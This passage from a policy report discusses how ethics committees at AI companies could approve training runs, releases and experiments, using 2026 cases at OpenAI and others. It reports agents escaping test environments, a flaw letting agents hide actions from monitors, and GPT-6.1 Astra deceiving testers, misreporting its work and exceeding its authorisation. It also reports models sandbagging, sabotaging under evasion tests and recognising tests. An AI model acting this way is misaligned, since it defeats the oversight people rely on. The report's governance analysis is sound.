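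The committee can use the same arithmetic to identify runs it can leave alone. With a forecast of 20, even a standard error of 15 leaves only about a 0.4% chance of crossing the threshold. Real forecasts probably miss by a wide margin more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the committee should treat such small figures as rough. The test is also only a proxy for what the model can do. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks had commitments to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a score of 50 may mean only that the testers did not try very hard.

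### When current rules require an assessment

Most frontier safety frameworks focus on models that already exist. According to METR, companies typically evaluate a model during training and before and after deployment. Nine of the twelve policies METR reviewed address how often to evaluate. Eight contain conditions for halting development, while Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment. METR made these counts in December 2025, using a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

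*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds in OpenAI's rules. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. Staff learn that a model is Critical by testing it, but the safeguards should already be in place by then. To have them in time, OpenAI must either forecast the model's capabilities before training or prepare as if it will be Critical.

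The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories must complete a full assessment of systemic risks before putting a model on the market, though not before each training run. Before then, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as an amount of compute or a stage of development. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A committee could use that estimate directly.

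| Policy | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025) | Before deployment at High; also during development at Critical | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risks |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | External deployment and some internal deployment | Assess and reduce the risks that EU and Californian law cover |
| OpenAI: training guidelines (2026) | Before a frontier RL run continues | Produce structured safety documentation |
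| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (2025) | When a model reaches the critical threshold | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| EU: Code of Practice (2025) | At trigger points, and in full before a model goes on the market | Run lighter tests, then a full assessment |

Frameworks also differ in who reviews a warning. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the warning and approve the response plan. This is closer to an ethics committee's work than a rule that engineers apply alone, but the review still starts only after a model has shown the capability.

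### What OpenAI decided in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

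Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained its two-week pause in RL training. Engineers used the time to isolate the training environments more securely, attack them in tests and extend monitoring. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run while staff trained and evaluated smaller models to gather evidence about behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended much the same approach three years earlier.

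OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. So the caution in early August was justified, at least by OpenAI's own evaluation.

Neither post names the person or committee that made these decisions. OpenAI writes only that "we" paused the training, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group advised first, as the framework sets out. In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open whether either body must see a training run before it starts.

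The September pause followed the escape onto the internet described earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and engineers had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Press accounts also attribute this pause to the company as a whole.

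A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An ethics committee deciding whether to restart a run could require such verification first.

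In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let some outsiders examine its training. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will investigate whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff told the assessors, Apollo can report that it declined, which gives the company a reason to cooperate.

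Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Interviews with employees may be especially valuable for a decision about training, because an engineer's doubts about a forecast might never appear in the formal report.

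OpenAI lost time by pausing while its rivals kept working. It cited this on 30 November when it proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. Anthropic delayed its new frontier models by six weeks at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.

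### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold, OpenAI called for safety cases in RL training. Buhl and colleagues explain that reviewers of a safety case assume a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

A safety case has four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument explains why the system meets that objective, perhaps because it lacks the ability to cause such harm or because the safeguards would hold. The evidence might include forecasts, tests of smaller models and reports from people who tried to break the safeguards. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as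 a maximum amount of compute and no internet access.

Stating the scope helps a committee recognize when a team has left it and needs a new safety case, for example by doubling the length of a run or connecting the model to a new tool. The numerical objective is harder to use because nobody can currently measure a one-in-ten-million risk from a language model. Buhl and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

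OpenAI's guidelines are more concrete about precautions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Staff and AI agents check the training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
- Automated graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide that reasoning from monitors.
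- Engineers store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.

Under OpenAI's proposed principles, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. These might include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Research leaders would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The individual veto would let one manager stop a run that the others want. But two of those three roles lead research, and the people in them may want the run to succeed. A committee whose members don't depend on the result could also have a veto.

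The guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, and they do not settle whether a company should begin pre-training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases in general for concentrating on deployment. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because they made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it passed the final tests. On this view, a safety case should begin before training, when managers can still reject a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

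Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. This is a serious risk when the research team writes the document and the team's own managers review it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective. A committee could guard against paper safety by asking a second team, with access to the same data, to write the best case against the training run.

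### A veto or approval in stages?

A critic might say that because forecasts are so unreliable, no committee should be able to block a training run based on one. A mistaken veto leaves expensive chips idle and lets less careful competitors get ahead. Researchers may also stop taking the committee seriously if it cancels their work because of a trend that might not continue.

A single forecast rarely justifies abandoning a model for good, as the critic says, but poor forecasts don't justify starting training either. In the example above, doubling the standard error raised the chance of crossing the threshold from 0.6% to 11%. Anyone who says the model's abilities can't be predicted also can't claim that it will be harmless. OpenAI acted on this principle in August, when it slowed Astra down without waiting for proof.

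Approving a training run in stages makes the decision depend less on the first forecast. The committee approves the run up to a checkpoint, where staff test the model and update the forecast. The run then stops unless the committee renews its approval. Before training begins, everyone agrees which results would require stronger safeguards and which would end the run. Otherwise the committee will be tempted to excuse a bad result because the company has already spent so much.

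Reviewing training in stages can miss a dangerous capability, because it may emerge between checkpoints or the model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The committee therefore still needs the power to veto a training run before it starts. It should use that veto when the company could not contain a model as capable as the high end of the forecast, because a checkpoint is of little use if the model has already escaped. Poor forecasts are a weaker objection here, since the company can usually get the veto lifted by improving its security.

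For the run with a forecast of 50 and a standard error of 8, the committee approves the first quarter because the company can contain a model that scores well above 60. At the checkpoint, staff raise the forecast to 53, but better evidence has reduced the standard error to 4. The chance of crossing the threshold has fallen from 11% to about 4% despite the higher forecast, so the committee lets the run continue. If the new forecast had been 58, the chance would have been about 31%, and the committee would have held the run until the company had installed the safeguards it had promised for models above 60.

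## Who decides whether a model is released?

At the large AI companies, senior managers usually decide whether to release a model, and a committee advises them. Most releases involve several decisions. A company can give a model to its own employees, to a few outside organisations or to every customer, and it can publish the weights. Later it can connect the model to new tools or relax its safeguards. A model that is safe enough for one of these steps may be dangerous in another, so a committee that approves them all in one vote will probably overlook something.

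### Why one approval is not enough

Companies deploy a model internally before releasing it, and internal deployment may give the model access to the systems that will train its successor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with High cyber capability to have safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. A model with High biological capability must be kept secure, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. This difference makes some sense, because a biological attack would probably need a malicious person, whereas a model skilled at cyberattacks could disable the monitoring on which other safeguards depend.

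When a company offers a model to selected outsiders, safety depends mostly on who they are. The committee would need to know how the company chose them, how it checked their identities, and what would happen if someone stole a customer's login. That evidence helps little when the model is open to the public, because the company then has to assume that some users are hostile and will keep trying prompts until one works.

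Publishing the weights lets anyone train the model further. Testers should therefore fine-tune the model themselves (train it briefly on extra examples) to see what others could make it do. OpenAI's framework recommends this for any model whose weights the company plans to release.

Changes after release are the easiest to miss, because the model may stay the same. OpenAI treats new features, fine-tuning for customers and the release of weights as new deployments if they make its earlier safety reports out of date. Such changes can come within weeks. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. By 29 September, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A committee that had approved Astra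 as a chatbot would need to ask whether anyone had tested it running for days without supervision.

Relaxing a safeguard is also a change. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it plans to keep adjusting them. Each adjustment may be sensible, but many small ones could together leave the public with a model that no committee would have approved in September.

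### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework but gave no date for it. It does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, so the newest is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Under version 2, a release goes through seven steps.

1. Staff check whether the framework covers the deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
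2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. They compare the scores with levels OpenAI set in advance and send the group a Capabilities Report.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.
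4. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they worked in tests, and the risk that remains.
5. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes other conditions.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
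7. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. The company writes that the group has no ability to "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. If five members doubted that a model was safe and the chair did not, the group could still recommend releasing it.

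The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, although it works only if directors learn of a problem in time. The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" but does not require its consent before each launch. Reversing a launch after a week would not undo what customers had already done with the model, even if it ended their access.

The group's standard is also vague. It has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed version 2's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs. It concluded that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. A precise number might be false precision, as the previous section argued about safety cases, but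 without any stated level of confidence, a committee can approve nearly anything without breaking the rules.

The gap is widest for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The published text describes a standard only for High. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before that update. OpenAI did describe stronger safeguards in its August and September posts, and these may amount to the missing standard. Even so, the company was setting the standard in the same weeks that it was preparing Astra to meet it.

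OpenAI's second set of rules for releases, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a much lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that might contribute to 200 deaths would fall below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, but would need an assessment under these rules. The rules also cover harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. For models in the European Union, the directors of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks. It is unclear how often they see a proposed release before the chief executive decides on it.

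### Who decides at other companies

The table shows the arrangements that the companies had published by 2025. Anthropic's entry comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. Google DeepMind's entry comes from its technical report on Gemini 2.5. Microsoft's comes from its Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI has a separate framework with the same name.

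| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Not clear |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

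Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager who looks after its safety policy, shares the release decision and so has more influence than OpenAI's advisory group. But the officer is one person who works for the chief executive, and is easier to pressure or quietly replace than a committee.

Microsoft's executives have to consider whether a model's benefits outweigh the risk that remains after safeguards. Including benefits in the rule is more candid than leaving them out, since managers will consider them anyway. But it also makes it easy for them to approve a doubtful model, because a company can nearly always describe large benefits, and its revenue depends on people believing in them.

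None of the four arrangements requires the consent of anyone who does not work for the company. How they differ in practice is hard to judge from policies alone, but what companies did with particular models can help show it.

### Early cases: GPT-2, AlphaFold and a test in India

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI presented each step as a decision by the company, without crediting a particular committee.

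GPT-2's staged release gave outside researchers nine months to study how convincing its text was and how to detect it. But in August two researchers connected with Brown University published their own version of the largest model, trained from scratch. After that, OpenAI's delay kept the model from far fewer people. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, but this doesn't prove that the caution was excessive, as critics claimed, because nobody knew it in February and waiting did little harm.

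DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold internally and then released it widely, publishing the code and a free database of predicted protein structures in July 2021. Such predictions are useful for designing medicines and conceivably for designing toxins. DeepMind wrote in 2022 that its Institutional Review Committee had considered the project and that the company had consulted more than 30 outside experts. This is one of the few cases in which a company has publicly named the internal body involved. However, DeepMind wrote the account itself, after a success, so it is better evidence that a review took place than that the review could have stopped the release.

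In the third case, a company went ahead without the approval it needed. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review products that used OpenAI's most powerful models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that a small trial had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

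The account rests on press reports and statements from the people involved, and neither company has published the board's records. Nobody has shown that the test harmed anyone. It matters because engineers at Microsoft could give users the model without any action by the board, so nothing enforced the approval rule. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that one of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee in passing, after a long board meeting at which management had not mentioned it. A company can prevent this kind of failure with software that blocks outside access to a model until the committee has recorded its approval.

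### The restricted models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software, and did not offer it to the public. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic also reports in the card that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting employees use an early version widely, because it was worried about damage to its own systems.

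The review rightly makes internal deployment a separate decision. One day is enough to notice a model that often breaks rules, but probably not one that does so once in ten thousand tasks. The restriction on release also depended on the managers' judgement, since the written policy would have let them sell the model to everyone.

OpenAI moved faster with Astra. It published its warning about the model's cyber capabilities, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching its conclusion about them. It judged the safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning.

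OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. So the public and the testers have the same underlying model but different permissions, and safeguards have to prevent the public from using the restricted abilities.

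OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and can ban accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. A committee therefore needs to see test results for the whole set of safeguards against a persistent attacker, as well as the refusal rate for a single request.

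OpenAI introduced a review that required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. OpenAI then restricted its deployment for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent. The company's experience using Astra internally shaped the monitoring it set up for customers, which is a good reason to treat internal deployment as a trial with its own results.

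OpenAI's posts do not name the people who approved Astra. The statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk" uses the wording of the Safety Advisory Group's test, so the group may well have recommended release. That is only an inference, and it does not show whether any member disagreed.

A few weeks later OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 and could handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within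 its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

The decision, made on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, is evidence that the company will sometimes give up a planned launch. It is weak evidence about committees, because it is unclear from Jain's published remarks and the press accounts who made the decision. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the chief executive may have decided without a recommendation from either.

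Jain also distinguished safety inside the company from the "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower bar for internal use is reasonable for some faults, such as rude answers or bad medical advice. It is harder to defend for a model that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions, because employees may let it edit the company's own code. When a committee rejects a model for public release, it should decide at the same meeting whether staff may keep using it.

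### What the committee should receive

A committee needs enough detail about the tests to question the results. The report should cover which version of the model the testers used, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and what has changed since. If engineers trained the model for two more weeks after the tests, the results describe an earlier version.

Reassuring test results need particular care. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. If a model fails none of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests the limit is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. The estimate also assumes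 that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them.

OpenAI added a warning of this kind to Astra's system card on 9 September, six days after the release. The company cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI deserves credit for adding the warning, but a committee should have such a warning before it votes.

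The committee should also hear from people who disagree. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, but the framework does not require anyone to record dissent. A simple remedy is to let each member and each lead tester attach a page of objections that goes unedited to the chief executive and the directors. Some staff will use this to repeat old arguments, but the pages are still worth reading because they might show, for example, that the person who ran the cyber tests would have delayed the release.

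The remaining risk should appear in plain words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model Astra, reports for example that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to detect trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that it had instructed the model to misbehave in these tests, and that Astra breaks rules less often than its predecessor overall. A committee would have to weigh Astra's apparently better behavior against the greater difficulty of detecting misbehavior.

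When the committee approves a release, it should also approve the conditions for withdrawing the model. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For models that European law covers, more training, a riskier use or a serious incident can require a new assessment. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but treats an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

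Six months is a long time for a product that changes every few weeks. The conditions would be more useful if they were measurable and someone were responsible for each. For example, the company might suspend a model's cyber features if its monitoring fails for more than an hour, or if outsiders publish a jailbreak that works on most attempts. The engineer on duty should be able to suspend them without approval, and the committee would decide later whether to restore access.

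### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can also harm people. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own security flaws. If attackers already have other capable models, every month of delay leaves some of those flaws open to attack.

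In simple terms, a delay is worthwhile if

Δp × H > D

where Δp is the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a company $800 million in lost sales, and would cost its customers $400 million in attacks that the model could have helped prevent. If a wrong release could cause $200 billion in damage, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that outcome by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the worst plausible damage is $1 billion, the delay costs more than it could possibly save.

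The company would calculate differently if it had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, or $20 billion, and ignored its customers' losses from the delay. It would then wait only if waiting lowered the probability of the damage by more than 4 percentage points. If the reduction is between 0.6 and 4 points, an early release benefits the company but harms the world as a whole. In these cases, a committee that considers outsiders would decide differently from a manager who considers only the company.

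No one can estimate such probabilities to within a percentage point, and the calculations leave out deaths. But they help show which assumption people disagree about. If one member thinks the worst case would cost $1 billion and another thinks $200 billion, they are unlikely to agree about a four-week delay, and they should ask for evidence about the worst case instead of arguing about the delay.

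Managers will also argue that a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous, so waiting achieves nothing. Sometimes they will be right, as the copy of GPT-2 showed. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. A rumour that a rival will launch next month would not meet these conditions. A committee could adopt the same test and ask for the evidence in writing.

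Limited access is often a workable compromise between releasing a model and delaying it. In the example above, the company could give the model to a few hundred organisations that defend important systems while testing continues. That might prevent most of the $400 million in attacks and recover some of the lost sales, with much less risk than a public launch. Access to the model's weights can't be limited this way, because the first people to receive them can pass them on to everyone else. Before the company publishes weights, the committee should ask for stronger evidence and a longer wait, and assume that every safeguard built into the model will eventually fail.

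## Which experiments need approval before they start?

An experiment can harm people even if its results never become a product. Researchers at an AI company may test how well a model attacks computers, train a model to cheat in order to study it, or try a change on customers who don't know they are taking part. Since the 1960s, universities have had committees that approve experiments in advance. The American version, the IRB, is the obvious model for a company, but it protects participants, who usually aren't the people most at risk from an AI experiment.

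### How an IRB works

The American rules followed a series of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors watched syphilis progress in Black men for 40 years without treating them. After the public learned of this and other abuses, federal agencies adopted a shared policy, the Common Rule, in 1991. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes the procedure. A researcher writes a protocol that explains the purpose of the study, why it needs these subjects, what will happen to them, how they will consent, and how the researcher will keep their data confidential. The board then decides how much scrutiny the study needs.

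Some harmless studies, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt. One experienced board member can approve certain other low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject them. The board has at least five members with varied backgrounds, including one from outside the institution. No member may review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that they will give informed consent.

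A university's managers can stop a study that its institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they cannot overrule the board's refusal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so it has no comparable power.

### Why it misses much AI research

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. It generally doesn't cover experiments that a company pays for itself, though other laws may, as they do for new drugs.

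Even in a university, an IRB reviews only research on human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom the researcher interacts with to obtain information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A study of public web pages often involves no human subjects, and a test of whether a model can break into a computer involves none.

The rules also limit which harms the board may consider. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), an IRB should not weigh "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This limit is sensible because without it, a board could block a study of welfare payments because its members disliked the policy the results might support. But in AI research, the main danger is often how others use the results.

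Removing that sentence would not be enough. If an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, the harm is immediate, but an IRB would still miss it because the other company's staff and customers aren't subjects of the test.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) lists AI studies that passed institutional review despite serious ethical problems, including studies that claimed image recognition systems could identify gay people or criminals from photographs. A board that asks only how researchers obtained and stored the photographs could approve such a study without considering how police might use the system.

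### Facebook and Reddit

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The average effect was tiny, but the researchers had no way of knowing how the change affected a user who was already severely depressed.

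Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. Hancock, who worked at Cornell University, had helped design the study, but Cornell's IRB concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. As a result, no IRB reviewed the plan before Facebook ran the experiment on users. In October 2014, after a public outcry, Facebook announced a stricter internal review for sensitive research.

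A committee reviewed the University of Zurich's plan for an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments there without telling members that language models had written them. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a member's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument.

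The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging in 2024. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university later formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

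The Zurich committee had seen the main problems in advance, but it had no power to refuse the experiment and no rule requiring new approval when the design changed. An AI company's committee needs both for experiments that deceive users or try to change their emotions or beliefs. It can leave the many harmless product tests, such as comparing two menu layouts, to the product team.

### Reviews that consider everyone else

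Stanford University built a separate review for harms that its IRB may not consider. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe its use in a large AI grant programme. Applicants also write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how they will reduce those risks. After the grant programme has judged the science, a panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statements and may ask for changes or discuss the project with the researchers. The university does not release the money until the review is complete.

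Bernstein and colleagues studied the first year. Every researcher who responded was willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The answers were also self-reported, and a design can change without becoming safer. Still, the result suggests that academics will tolerate a review of social risks if it helps them with their work.

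A company could copy the link between review and funding by withholding computing power until a project has completed its review. The timing would be harder to copy, because a grant programme may choose projects once a year, whereas an AI company's engineers can start dozens of experiments in an afternoon.

Biosafety committees, which review work with altered genes and dangerous microbes, are better suited to immediate danger. They exist to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment, whether or not an experiment has human subjects. Jordan proposes an AI research committee with the structure of a biosafety committee and some features of the boards that review research on people and animals. It would review riskier projects more closely.

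The biosafety rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) show how such levels work. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe certain kinds of drug resistance it would not acquire naturally, need approval from both the NIH director and the local committee. Many experiments with disease agents need only the local committee's approval. Scientists can begin some lower-risk work as soon as they notify the committee, and the least risky work is exempt. The comparison with AI is imperfect because biologists classify most microbes by what they are known to do. A new model has no such record, and the experiment may be meant to measure its abilities.

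Jordan also describes the principles that guide animal research: replace the animals if possible, reduce their number, and refine the procedure so that they suffer less. These principles adapt well to hazardous AI experiments. A committee can ask whether a simulation could replace the real internet, whether 50 attempts would be enough instead of 5,000, and whether the experiment could use a weaker model.

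The Ada Lovelace Institute studied existing research ethics committees through workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and eight expert interviews. It found that members were often unpaid volunteers who lacked the time or training to judge AI projects. Committees typically reviewed a project once, before it began, although many harms became visible only later. Corporate committees tended to have more resources, but they rarely published their procedures or decisions, and they required outside experts to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Among other things, the institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as when researchers collect data and before they publish.

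Some of this has since changed at the largest companies. OpenAI now reviews its models at several stages and has let in outside assessors, though it still doesn't publish its reviews of individual experiments. The problem has changed more. In 2022 the institute worried mainly that flawed research would cause harm later, through the products built on it, but by 2026 experiments themselves were causing harm.

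### The experiments most likely to cause harm directly

Researchers often remove a model's safeguards to test for dangerous capabilities, because if the model refuses to attack a computer, they learn little about whether it could. They have to turn off a filter that would block the attack, but they can keep a monitor that watches for attempts to leave the test environment, since it wouldn't affect the measurement. The committee should therefore ask for a list of the safeguards that will be off, with a reason for each.

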